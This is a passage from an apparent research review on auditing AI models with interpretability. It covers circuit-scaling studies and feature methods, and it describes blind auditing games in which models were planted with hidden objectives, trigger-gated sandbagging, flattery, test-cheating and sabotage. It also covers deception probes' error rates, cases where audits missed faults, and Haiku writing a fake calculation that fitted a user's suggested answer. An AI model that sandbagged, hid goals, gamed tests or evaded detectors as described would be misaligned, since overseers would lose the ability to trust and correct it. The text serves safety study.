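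The same difficulty applies to a single feature. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, warn that a feature may seem to represent a concept but fail to activate on some examples of it, partly because other features can absorb those cases. They recommend measuring how many true examples the feature detects. Auditors can do this for a concept such as insecure code, because they can collect examples and check them independently, but they have no such examples of deception that a model has successfully concealed.

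## Studies of whether explanations carry over to larger models

Auditors could learn more from small models if they knew which findings also hold in large ones. If a method worked at both sizes, they could use it to study the audited model directly. If large models also used the same algorithms as small ones, auditors would know roughly what to look for. If the components matched too, down to single attention heads, auditors could reuse an old explanation with few new tests. Researchers have used their methods to find real mechanisms in large models. Algorithms have carried over for a few simple tasks, mostly within one family of models, but components can change even while a single model is training.

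### Multiple-choice answers in Chinchilla

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) applied methods used on small models to Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many as GPT-2 small. The study used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with answers labelled A to D. It covered only how the model finds the letter that goes with the right answer, not how it determines which answer is right.

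Because the residual stream is a sum, one run of the model is enough to measure how much every component adds directly to each letter's logit. The researchers measured each contribution to the correct letter, relative to the average of the four letters, over 128 prompts from six subjects in which Chinchilla does especially well. The model has 80 layers, each with 64 heads and an MLP, for a total of 5,200 components. Of these, 32 heads and 13 MLPs supplied 80% of the summed positive contributions, a total that excludes components that consistently lower the correct letter's score. When the researchers copied the activations of all 45 from one question into a run on another, the model mostly chose the letter that was correct for the first question.

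Some heads, which the researchers call "correct letter" heads, attend from the end of the prompt to the label of the right answer and copy that letter to the output. Other heads attend about equally to all four labels, or mostly to one letter regardless of the answer. Most of the MLPs strongly improve performance on one or two letters and sometimes reduce it on the others.

Research on small models suggested a different mechanism, in which the model copies each answer's label to the answer's text and then attends to that text, much as induction heads do. Lieberum and colleagues ruled this out because the heads attend to the labels instead. An auditor who had assumed that the large model worked like a small one would have looked for the wrong mechanism.

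The two components with the largest direct contributions had much less effect when the researchers patched them individually, and nobody found a satisfying explanation. By contrast, ranking components by direct contribution understates the importance of a head in layer 24, which matters mainly because it passes information about the right answer to the correct-letter heads.

### When the labels change

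To predict what the correct letter heads would do on other prompts, the researchers needed to know what information the heads use. Each head forms a query at the end of the prompt and compares it with a key at each label. The label whose key matches best gets the most attention. The researchers could compress these queries and keys to three dimensions without hurting performance on the MMLU questions. In those three dimensions, the keys for A, B, C and D formed the corners of a tetrahedron.

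They hypothesized that the space encodes an item's place in a list, so that a head attends to "the second item", for example. They tested this by changing the prompts.

- **Different punctuation, or no introductory sentence.** The compressed queries and keys worked about as well as before.
- **Random capital letters, such as O, E, B and P.** They achieved only a third to a half of the expected improvement.
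- **The numbers 1 to 4.** Chinchilla itself did badly, and the correct letter heads seemed to contribute nothing.

The heads therefore seem to respond partly to an item's place in the list and partly to the specific letters A to D. Lieberum and colleagues described a head in a few lines of pseudocode, but say its variable names are only approximately correct. They expect the missing details to matter on adversarial inputs, such as a question with the labels 1, 2, C and D.

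The explanation holds on the prompts it was based on but weakens after a minor change. The study gives good evidence that circuit methods can find important components in a 70-billion-parameter model, but much weaker evidence that researchers can then determine what those components represent.

### Abilities that small models lack

Lieberum and colleagues also tested two smaller models from the Chinchilla family. They scored each model on the letter it chose and, separately, on the answer text to which it assigned the highest probability. Random guessing would score 25%.

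| Parameters | Accuracy by letter | Accuracy by text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion-parameter model had some of the knowledge but couldn't connect it to the letter of the right answer. To confirm this, the researchers wrote questions that needed no knowledge, such as which of four options corresponds to the word fragment "conce". Again, only the largest model did better than chance. The smaller ones could narrow the answer to A, B, C or D, but couldn't identify the correct letter.

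Researchers could not have found this circuit by studying the two smaller models, however thoroughly, because neither had a working version of the ability that the circuit produces. Explanations of small models have the same limit for the capabilities that worry auditors most, since these tend to appear first in the newest and largest systems.

Lieberum and colleagues, however, think the smaller models probably failed because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, not because the task is inherently hard for a network. Researchers might therefore train a small model to do the task and study that model instead. They would still have to show that the large model does the task the same way.

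### The same circuits across the Pythia models

The results are more encouraging for tasks that small models can already do. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) studied Pythia, a family of open models with 154 saved copies of each model from different points in training. It covered four tasks: the "Mary" and "John" task, the greater-than task with years, picking "he" or "she" to match a name, and making a verb agree with its subject. The researchers traced circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They tested only the behaviour of the models with 6.9 billion and 12 billion parameters, because tracing circuits in those would have taken too much computation.

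For each task and each saved copy, the researchers used a gradient method to find the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the full model's performance. The search considered at most 5% of the model's connections. Each task had only 70 to 200 examples.

Similar types of attention head appeared across the models after roughly the same amount of training. Induction heads emerged in most models soon after 2 billion tokens of training, and name mover heads emerged between about 2 billion and 8 billion. These heads appeared just before the models learned the tasks or as they learned them.

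Individual heads were much less stable. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began acting as a name mover after 4 billion tokens of training and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. Another head, which had helped the model continue sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday", lost that function near the end of training, just as a head six layers later began performing it. The model's performance barely changed. An audit finding that names a particular head can therefore become wrong after further training, even if the system performs about as well as before.

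Tigges and colleagues returned to the "Mary" and "John" task to check whether the algorithm had also changed. They divided the algorithm into three steps: detecting the repeated name, steering attention away from it, and producing the other name. For each step, they disabled the heads they thought responsible and compared the effect with that of disabling everything that could influence the step. The heads generally accounted for more than 50% of the full effect, and those that produce the answer accounted for more than 70%. These shares stayed stable through training and were also high in the larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters.

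This is good evidence that the main steps carry over. But where the share is 50%, half of the measured effect comes from components that the explanation doesn't mention, and those could differ from model to model. The heads that it does mention also differed. The 160-million-parameter model's circuit had no duplicate token heads, while the larger models' circuits did. The negative name movers in GPT-2 small lower the score of the correct name, but heads of the same type help the Pythia models by lowering the score of the wrong one. Someone who recognised this type of head in a new model could easily be wrong about whether it helps or hurts.

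Larger models also tended to have circuits with more components. The correlation between model size and circuit size ranged from 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task. However, the larger models' circuits changed less during training.

The Pythia models share an architecture and were trained on the same data, which probably makes their algorithms more alike than those of models from different companies. Small changes in architecture switched the modular-addition networks from one algorithm to another. All four tasks were also easy enough that every model except the smallest performed about equally well by the end of training. Tigges and colleagues consider it "very possible" that harder tasks, which allow a larger range of solutions, would show different trends. Their results provide little evidence about the harder abilities that distinguish frontier models.

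### Features from production models

Feature extraction has also moved from toy networks to commercial models. An Anthropic team first used SAEs successfully on a single-layer transformer. Eight months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported features from Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized production model. Some features responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the team had trained the SAEs only on text. Others responded to insecure code, flattery, deception or dangerous content.

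The largest SAE had about 34 million features, but about 65% of them never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves some 12 million. Fewer than 300 were active on an average token. The features explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations at a layer halfway through the network. The researchers chose that layer because they expected to find abstract concepts there, and the variance figure applies only to that layer.

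The unexplained variance may matter more than its size suggests, because a weak signal can strongly affect the output. In 2024, OpenAI researchers passed GPT-4's activations through an SAE with 16 million features, and the model then predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. Google DeepMind has since released Gemma Scope 2, a set of similar tools for its open Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters, so outside researchers can examine features in models of that size without a company's permission.

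Labels become a separate problem when there are millions of features. Templeton and colleagues named one feature after the Golden Gate Bridge because nearly all of its strongest activations occur in references to the bridge, but it also activates more weakly for other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. A forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, argues that the name gives a false sense of security because most of the feature's activations have nothing to do with the bridge. An auditor who relied on a "deception" feature would need to know what it responds to at every activation level that triggers an alarm.

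Even an accurate "deception" label on a feature wouldn't show that the model deceives anyone, because any model that can discuss fraud probably has such features. Templeton and colleagues warn readers not to infer too much from their existence, since knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things.

### Replacement models and attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trace how a model gets from a prompt to an answer, which a list of features at one layer doesn't show. They built a replacement model, in which features from a cross-layer transcoder take the place of the MLP neurons. Unlike an SAE, a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The researchers trained transcoders for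 a small 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight production model, released in October 2024.

On its own, the best replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so it left out the easiest cases. The error in reproducing MLP outputs was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku, the larger model, even though Haiku's transcoder had 30 million features and the 18-layer model's had 10 million.

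To study a particular prompt, the researchers correct the replacement model. They add the missing part of each MLP output back in as an "error node", which has no interpretation, and copy the attention patterns from the original model. These corrections guarantee that the output matches the original model's exactly, so the match is not evidence that the two models use the same mechanism.

An attribution graph then shows how much each active feature, input token and error node contributes to later features and to the output. A full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so the researchers remove the less influential parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by about 20%.

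In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used these graphs to study Haiku. In one case, they prompted it for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin", and a direct one from "Dallas" to "Austin". To test the longer path, they suppressed the "Texas" features in the real model and activated "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland. Haiku then output "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that Haiku used the intermediate step, and the team found it in a commercial model without first studying a smaller one.

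### What attribution graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues roughly estimate that they obtained "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, and say that even these explanations capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The prompts weren't a random sample of Haiku's use, so the rate could be higher or lower for the questions an auditor would ask. Explaining a quarter of prompts is also far too little to support a claim that the model has no harmful mechanism.

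Attention is the largest omission. Because the researchers copy the attention patterns, a graph can show what information moved between words but not why the model moved it. They asked Haiku when the Second World War ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A to C. The graph attributes the answer "B" mainly to a feature that is active just after the correct label, and doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers manually found three "correct answer" features that play a crucial role, but they could only guess at the rest. The method also can't explain ordinary induction, which researchers had already understood in two-layer models, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that this might count as a regression.

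Coverage can also drop sharply on unusual inputs. In one test, a user asked for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling and capitals, and Haiku refused. Almost all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the refusal. The transcoder's training data probably included little text of this kind. Auditors use strange prompts to look for weaknesses, so coverage in their tests is likely to be worse than average.

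Graphs normally include only active features, but an inactive feature can be the important one. Haiku's "can't answer" features are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. When the model invents a fact about an unfamiliar person, something may have wrongly switched off the "can't answer" features. Researchers can add an inactive feature to the graph, but only if they already suspect it matters.

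The researchers tested the graphs by intervening on the original model, and the results broadly agreed. When they changed a feature, the replacement model predicted the effect reasonably well one layer later, but its errors grew considerably over many layers. Most published tests changed whole groups of features at once, so they provide weaker evidence about any single feature.

Arithmetic allows a more direct comparison with small networks. Ameisen and colleagues ran Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For 36 + 59, some features estimate the rough size of the answer, while others work like a lookup table and determine that a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The trigonometric method that Nanda and colleagues found in their one-layer network seems to carry over in part, mixed with other strategies. Kantamneni and Tegmark separately found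 signs of it in language models. Ameisen and colleagues think their own features, though they look different, largely show the same calculation at high and low precision. Some features, such as one for numbers beginning with 95, don't fit the trigonometric description.

Even here, the researchers mislabelled many features when they relied on examples of text alone. For example, they took the feature for "6 plus 9" to mean "the sum ends in 5", which would also cover 7 + 8. They could correct such mistakes by checking every sum, but errors in the labels of refusal features would be much harder to find.

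### Small circuits and unlikely outputs

The size of a circuit depends on how much of the output it has to reproduce. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method for finding the part of a model, at any chosen size, that best approximates the model's full output. Across a variety of language models, a small part, mostly components in early layers, could reconstruct the most likely next tokens.

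This makes small circuits look less surprising but less reassuring. A circuit that reproduces the likely tokens may omit the parts of the model that determine unlikely ones, such as the first word of a rare harmful answer.

The coverage figures for different models also cannot be ranked on one scale, because they measure different things and none is a share of everything the model can do. The 80% for Chinchilla is a share of direct contributions to a letter's score, the 65% for Claude 3 Sonnet is a share of the variance at one layer, and the quarter for Haiku is a share of prompts.

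### Post-training and expert routing

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further to be a helpful assistant. Tigges and colleagues studied only the first stage. The second stage, called post-training, can change when a feature becomes active. Lindsey and colleagues found this in a model that other researchers had deliberately given a hidden goal. The model had been trained on fictional documents about biases in the systems that score AI answers during training, and had then learned to exploit those biases.

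In ordinary text, one feature was active almost only in passages about the fictional study or its biases. But it was active in all 100 short questions and statements that the researchers presented as a conversation with an assistant, and in only one of them without that format. A label based on ordinary text would have been accurate but would have missed the feature's role in the finished assistant. The method carried over better than such a label would have, since the researchers found the feature with a transcoder that had never been trained on conversations.

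Mixture-of-experts models create a different problem because each layer contains many alternative MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. If a layer has 128 experts and uses 8 per token, about 94% of its experts are inactive for that token. A study based on a narrow set of prompts might never activate some experts. Patching is also harder to interpret, because changing an early activation can make the router pick different experts. The researcher may then be measuring the effect of the new routing rather than the effect of the component being studied. Chinchilla and Pythia have no routers, so studies of them provide no evidence about these effects.

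### Long reasoning and tool use

An attribution graph explains one token, but a model that reasons at length may write thousands before it answers. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so a decision can depend on a long chain of earlier steps. If it depended on 20 steps, and researchers had an independent 90% chance of explaining each one, they would explain the whole chain about 12% of the time.

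Auditors can read a model's written reasoning, but it may not describe the real computation. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a problem that required the cosine of 23,423 and told it what answer the user had got. Haiku wrote what looked like a calculation, but the graph showed it working backwards from the user's answer to find an intermediate value that would fit. When the researchers suggested a different answer, Haiku's reasoning led to that one instead. This is one of the more useful results for auditors, because the graph revealed something they couldn't have seen in the text. However, Lindsey and colleagues point out that they already had a clear guess about what they would find, and that an auditor often wouldn't.

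When a model uses tools, part of the computation takes place outside the network. The model may query a search engine, run a program or read a file, and the result becomes new input that no researcher chose. An explanation of the network can't show whether the program has a bug or whether a web page contains malicious instructions. Lieberum and colleagues limit their account of Chinchilla's components to the exact distribution of prompts they tested. The distribution of inputs to a system that uses tools changes whenever the tools or the websites change, even if the developer never updates the model.

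## Blind audits of models with planted faults

Auditing games are the closest researchers have come to measuring a detection rate. In these games, one team trains a fault into a model and another tries to find it without knowing what it is. The games also test interpretability under the conditions auditors would face, in limited time and alongside methods that take less effort and may work just as well.

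### Four teams and one hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) describe the best-known auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They used the model that Lindsey and colleagues later examined, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had learned to exploit biases in the systems that score AI answers. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), this is the company's only major exercise in which researchers worked extensively to make the fault hard to discover. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it.

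This result does not show that SAEs were responsible for the teams' success. Seth and Sankarapu write that teams with interpretability tools did materially better than the team without access to data, but the successful teams had the training data as well as the tools. The data included documents describing the biases, so a team could in principle find those documents with a text search and work out the objective without looking at any activations.

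Lindsey and colleagues found a feature inside the model that they linked to the biases. An investigator could have used it to work out what to search for in the data, but Lindsey and colleagues already knew the model's objective when they found it. To separate the contribution of the SAEs from that of the data, the game would have needed one team with SAEs but no data and another with data but no SAEs. The result is good evidence that wider access helps auditors, but it doesn't show how much of the help came from explaining the model.

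It also concerns only one fault, so more teams would have given a better estimate of how often people find this objective, but not of how often they find hidden objectives in general.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, some versions flatter every user, some subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the given tests. Of the four versions with each behaviour, two learned it from example conversations and two from documents describing it. Within each pair, the researchers used a weaker method to train one version not to confess and a stronger method to train the other.

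The investigator, an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and set its instructions. In 12 of the 13 set-ups it also had an extra tool, but none of the tools gave it the training data. After a fixed amount of work, the agent made ten guesses, and another AI model judged whether any of them matched the planted behaviour. The agent ran 16 times for each model and set-up, or 11,648 times in total.

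The most successful tools needed no access to the model's internals.

| Extra tool | Runs in which the agent found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The model continues plain text; a second AI writes varied prompts | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's next message; same help | 53.2% |
| The agent chooses the first words of the model's answer; same help | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the second AI | 34.5–35.0% |
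| Results from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Pushing the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Five of the tools were white-box tools. For models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, these raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference for the corresponding models that had learned from conversations. For models with the stronger training, they made the agent's results about 4 percentage points worse. SAEs gave little benefit for any type of model. Activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations, were among the strongest white-box tools. (Natural language autoencoders, which *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes as translating activations into readable text, have a similar purpose.)

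Some gains were much larger than the averages. In one version of the model that is sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in only 1 of 16 runs by chatting. It succeeded in 8 runs with SAEs, because features related to regulation and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. The agent did better still with other tools, succeeding in 14 runs with activation oracles and 15 with each of two black-box tools.

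### Good evidence that investigators fail to use

Some tools found relevant evidence when the researchers tested them alone but didn't help the agent, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. In the model that cheats on programming problems, SAEs found features for the input and output formats used in programming competitions. This description of the model's activations was accurate, but the agent couldn't turn it into the right hypothesis. It asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for the specific form of cheating.

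Other tools misled the agent. When the researchers pushed models towards honesty, the models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time on those. The agent also neglected useful tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion without help, the agent never tried it.

Sheshadri and colleagues expect that this gap may narrow as agents improve, and the investigator, Haiku 4.5, is a small model by current standards. Still, accurate labels don't guarantee that an SAE will help anyone find a fault.

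The tools that helped seem to have worked partly by recovering training data from the model. Some models had learned their faults from documents by being trained to continue the text, and text completion with help from a second AI succeeded in more than 80% of runs on them. Another model had a planted habit of giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback, which none of the white-box tools helped to find. But when the model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. Together with the earlier game, these results suggest that auditors should ask for the training data before asking for an SAE, at least when they suspect a fault that the data would openly reveal.

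These success rates are probably higher than an auditor could expect, because the agent knew that every model had a hidden behaviour and it had ten guesses. An auditor who made ten guesses about a sound model would raise ten false alarms.

### A game with sound models in it

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK AI Security Institute that penalised false alarms. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team of three or four people had to say which were sandbagging. The two sandbaggers were versions of Llama 3.3 70B that imitated a much weaker model unless a hidden trigger unlocked their full ability. The other three models were benign, but the red team had given two of them odd habits to make them look suspicious.

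The blue team had the weights of all five models and a weaker model that it knew to be benign. It spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and running deception probes. Then it had 80 more hours in which it could also train the models. The table gives its estimates of the probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it actually did | Before training access | With training access |
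|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed only on a hacking task | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign; overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign; sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign; a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

At first the team classified only one model correctly. It suspected all three benign models and recommended deploying only Cedar, which was a sandbagger. With training access, it classified two correctly. The scoring rules rewarded confident answers, so the team probably exaggerated its estimates, but the errors were real. The mistake about Yew is especially awkward because Yew was a copy of the benign reference model with extra layers that did nothing. The team expected a model of that apparent size to be more capable, so it mistook ordinary weakness for concealment.

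The most useful method was to train a model on one correct answer to a task and see how much it improved. The training restored Cedar's full performance on every task. Taylor and colleagues later found that the same method would have raised Oak's score on the hacking task by about 35 percentage points, but the blue team had run out of time to try it. Benign models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, so the team remained suspicious of it.

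Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging before they measure a model's abilities, even if they can't tell whether there was any. The training requires access to the weights but no explanation of how the model underperforms. An auditor who only needs to know what a model can do might not need interpretability, but finding out whether the model was hiding something remains a harder problem.

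The blind game excluded SAEs because preparing them for every model would have taken too long. When Taylor and colleagues later tried them on the two sandbagging models, some of the most active features concerned programming errors, hedging and refusal, which look like signs of sandbagging. But the original Llama model also had a prominent feature for refusing unethical requests during the tests, although it wasn't refusing anything, so a blind team could easily have accused it of sandbagging too. Taylor and colleagues were divided on whether SAEs would have helped, and they warn that success by people who already know the answer is weak evidence that a blind team would have won.

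### Deception probes and their error rates

Deception probes had looked very accurate in earlier work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). Seth and Sankarapu report that, in realistic scenarios, linear probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses at a false-positive rate of 1%. The probes scored a random deceptive response higher than a random honest one with a probability between 0.96 and 0.999.

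Even with these rates, an auditor would have a difficult job if deception is rare. Suppose a model deceives in 1 of every 1,000 responses, and the auditor checks 10,000. A probe that catches 95% of deceptive responses would flag 9 or 10 of the 10 deceptive ones, along with about 100 honest ones. An entirely honest model would also produce about 100 flags, give or take 10 or so by chance. The number of flags would therefore barely distinguish the two models, and someone would have to read the flagged responses and recognise deception in them.

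The probes did worse in the sandbagging game, though they were arguably the best method the blue team had before it could train the models. The team built them by telling each model to play an honest or a dishonest character making statements about the world, then training a classifier to tell the two apart. Cedar scored clearly higher than the benign reference model on many tasks. After the game, the researchers confirmed that Cedar also scored higher when it was underperforming than when they unlocked it. This held even after they accounted for whether its answers were correct, so the probe was probably not just detecting mistakes.

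But double negatives and repeated answer options also set the probes off, as the red team had hoped. The blue team could see what was causing these alarms but couldn't remove the effect cleanly. The mistake with Maple came from the baseline, a small set of ordinary conversations against which the model's scores looked high. The difference disappeared when the researchers later used a larger and more varied set. A false-positive rate measured on one kind of text can be badly wrong for another.

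Before relying on a probe, the blue team told the model to underperform and checked whether the probe's scores rose. Oak's probe failed this test, so the team ignored it, which prevented a mistake but left the team with no probe for Oak. The team also distrusted Cedar's probe, which had given the correct result. An audit needs a way to decide which internal evidence to believe, and in this game that was harder than obtaining the evidence.

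Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, raise a more basic problem in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025). To measure a detector's error rates, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and the paper argues that they currently lack such examples. A false statement counts as deception only if the model means to mislead, and its output alone doesn't establish that. Cedar, for example, learned to copy a weaker model in certain conditions, but Taylor and colleagues doubt that it had any robust conception of itself as underperforming. If a probe doesn't activate on such a model, the probe may have missed a deception, or there may have been none.

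### The model that Anthropic's audit missed

Anthropic has also tested its own audits on deliberately misaligned models. These audits combine many methods, so the tests show how well the whole process works, not how much interpretability adds to it. Anthropic counts four such exercises up to April 2026 and says its audits caught the misaligned models in all but the latest. In that one, the model inserted flaws into code only after a particular pattern of use across several sessions. The researchers chose this behaviour because it would be hard to catch in an audit, but they hadn't trained the model to avoid mentioning it.

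Anthropic concludes from the failure only that its audits may miss behaviour that rarely or never occurs in the situations they cover. But its monitoring detected the harmful behaviour when it occurred, and its tools for checking training data flagged the data used to create the model. Anthropic also says that the way its staff currently use its models wouldn't trigger the fault, though it concedes that a new tool could change that. This is a reasonable argument about total risk, but it depends on monitoring that an auditor of the model alone wouldn't see, and an outside auditor can't use it to support a claim that the model has no such fault.

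In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi thinks the exercise confirms that a misaligned model could pass every test with a fairly simple strategy, if it adopted one during training without anyone noticing. He was still confident that Anthropic was right about the alignment of Claude Mythos Preview, the model under assessment.

Most of the earlier tests were easier. An automated agent identified 7 of 10 odd behaviours that researchers had given Claude 3.5 Sonnet through its instructions. One of the three it missed was passive research sandbagging, which resembled ordinary weakness. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested auditors on three models trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to hide it, and on two benign models. A person working with an automated agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither benign model. *AI Safety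 at the Frontier* (2026) adds that the agents alone missed subtle sabotage, so someone had to read the transcripts. Treutlein and colleagues claim only that an audit would catch a current Claude model if it were openly trying to sabotage Anthropic.

### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose auditors think there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain fault, and their method never raises false alarms. If the method detects half of all such faults, a clean audit lowers that chance to 0.05/0.95, or 5.3%. If it detects 95% of them, the chance falls to 0.005/0.905, or 0.55%. The conclusion depends almost entirely on the detection rate, and auditing games can't yet measure it very precisely.

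Suppose auditors play four independent games and find the planted fault every time. If their true detection rate were only 47%, they would still do this about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). So at 95% confidence, they can't rule out missing up to 53% of faults. If they do miss that many, a clean audit lowers a 10% chance of a fault only to 5.5%.

Anthropic's actual record was three successes in four exercises. If we treat these as independent trials of a single method, then by the same calculation the miss rate could be as high as about 75%, and the chance of a fault after a clean audit could be as high as 7.7%. This is only a rough guide because the exercises used different models, faults and methods, but it shows that a few successes establish little.

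Repeating an audit on the same few faults gives better estimates for those faults, but doesn't show how well the auditing agent would do on others. AuditBench has thousands of runs but only 14 behaviours, and results varied enormously between them. With chat alone, the agent found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to mistaken users in only 17.

An average can also combine two different detection rates. Text completion with help from a second AI found the behaviour in 58% of runs overall, but in about 85% of runs on models that had learned it from documents, which implies only about 31% for models that had learned it from conversations. If we treat these as detection rates and again start from a 10% chance of a fault, a clean audit leaves a 1.7% chance of a fault learned from documents but a 7.1% chance of one learned from conversations. Auditors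 who don't know how a fault would have arisen can't tell which figure applies.

False alarms make the calculation worse. If a method flags a share f of sound models, the chance of a fault after a clean audit becomes

p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

This is lower than p only if r is greater than f, that is, if the method flags faulty models more often than sound ones. In the first part of the sandbagging game, the blue team flagged one of the two sandbaggers and all three benign models, so its approval was, if anything, evidence that a model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues say they can't estimate these rates from one blue team and ten models, five of which came from an easier trial game.

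### Planted and natural faults

The games measure how well auditors find planted faults. The results are useful in an audit only if accidental faults are about as hard to find, but there are reasons to think they could be easier or harder.

Planted faults may be easier to find than real misalignment. Researchers usually add them with a short, narrow round of extra training, which changes a small and fairly interpretable part of the model. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a fault that develops more diffusely may not produce such a localized change. A planted fault also has a short description that an investigator can guess, and real misalignment may not. One correct answer was enough to restore the sandbaggers' performance, but Taylor and colleagues caution that a model pursuing its own goal might resist this treatment.

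They also give reasons why real sandbagging may be easier to catch than the sandbagging in their study. Their red team trained the models directly to underperform, so the models never had to decide when and how to do it. A current model that sandbagged for its own reasons would probably have to work that out in its written reasoning, where auditors could read it. A deception probe might also catch a model more easily if the model knew it was hiding something. But real sandbagging could also be harder to catch, because the rules prevented the red team from training its models to evade white-box detectors, and a developer who used such detectors in training could accidentally train a model to evade them.

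How researchers plant a fault can matter as much as the fault itself. Averaged over all the tools, the AuditBench agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. Taylor and colleagues saw a similar effect when they added random noise to models' weights to disrupt sandbagging. The noise roughly doubled the scores of models they had only told to underperform. For models trained to underperform, the best scores with noise were only about 9% higher than normal on tasks where they underperformed, and about 4% higher on tasks where they didn't. Researchers who tested the method only on models told to underperform would have greatly overestimated it.

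Anthropic came closer to natural faults by training four versions of Claude Sonnet 4 with realistic variants of its normal training process. An automated audit rated all four as less well aligned than comparable models without the fault, and a brief manual review found deception serious enough to start a major investigation. But the review also found some concerning behaviour, though less, in all four comparison models. Anthropic attributes this to how it trained them. The results are encouraging evidence that audits can detect such faults, but weaker evidence that they can clear a sound model.

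Anthropic also distinguishes misalignment that affects most of what a model does from misalignment that appears only in rare contexts. It expects audits to be better at finding the first kind, which it considers more dangerous, and relies more on monitoring for the second. If accidental faults mostly appear in rare contexts, success against models that misbehave often will be little evidence that audits can find them.

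At least one natural fault has already escaped an audit. After a cybersecurity incident involving Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic investigated the model's biased reasoning and could not trace it to a single cause in training. It acknowledged that its pre-release audit had not warned of misalignment this severe. Nobody can calculate a miss rate from such cases, because missed natural faults are counted only if somebody later notices them.

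## Interpretability in assessments of deployed frontier models

Anthropic uses interpretability tools on its models before release and publishes some of the results. The researchers study the large model itself, mostly by reading or altering its activations, so they don't have to argue that a circuit found in GPT-2 small also exists in Claude. It is harder to establish whether their findings are correct, because the faults in these assessments are not planted and the right answers aren't known in advance.

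### How a natural language autoencoder works

An SAE rewrites an activation as a sum of features, which someone then has to label. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead describes the activation in English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) presented the method and reported how Anthropic had used it in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. An NLA has two language models, a verbaliser and a reconstructor, which both start as copies of the model under study. Training repeats five steps.

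1. Run the model on some text and save the activation at one token, from a layer in the middle or later part of the network.
2. Give this activation to the verbaliser in place of one word in a fixed prompt. The verbaliser writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens.
3. Give the reconstructor only the explanation. It tries to produce the original activation.
4. Measure the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction.
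5. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce this distance, and reward the verbaliser for explanations that led to small distances.

The researchers report success as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average activation)

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA gives 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

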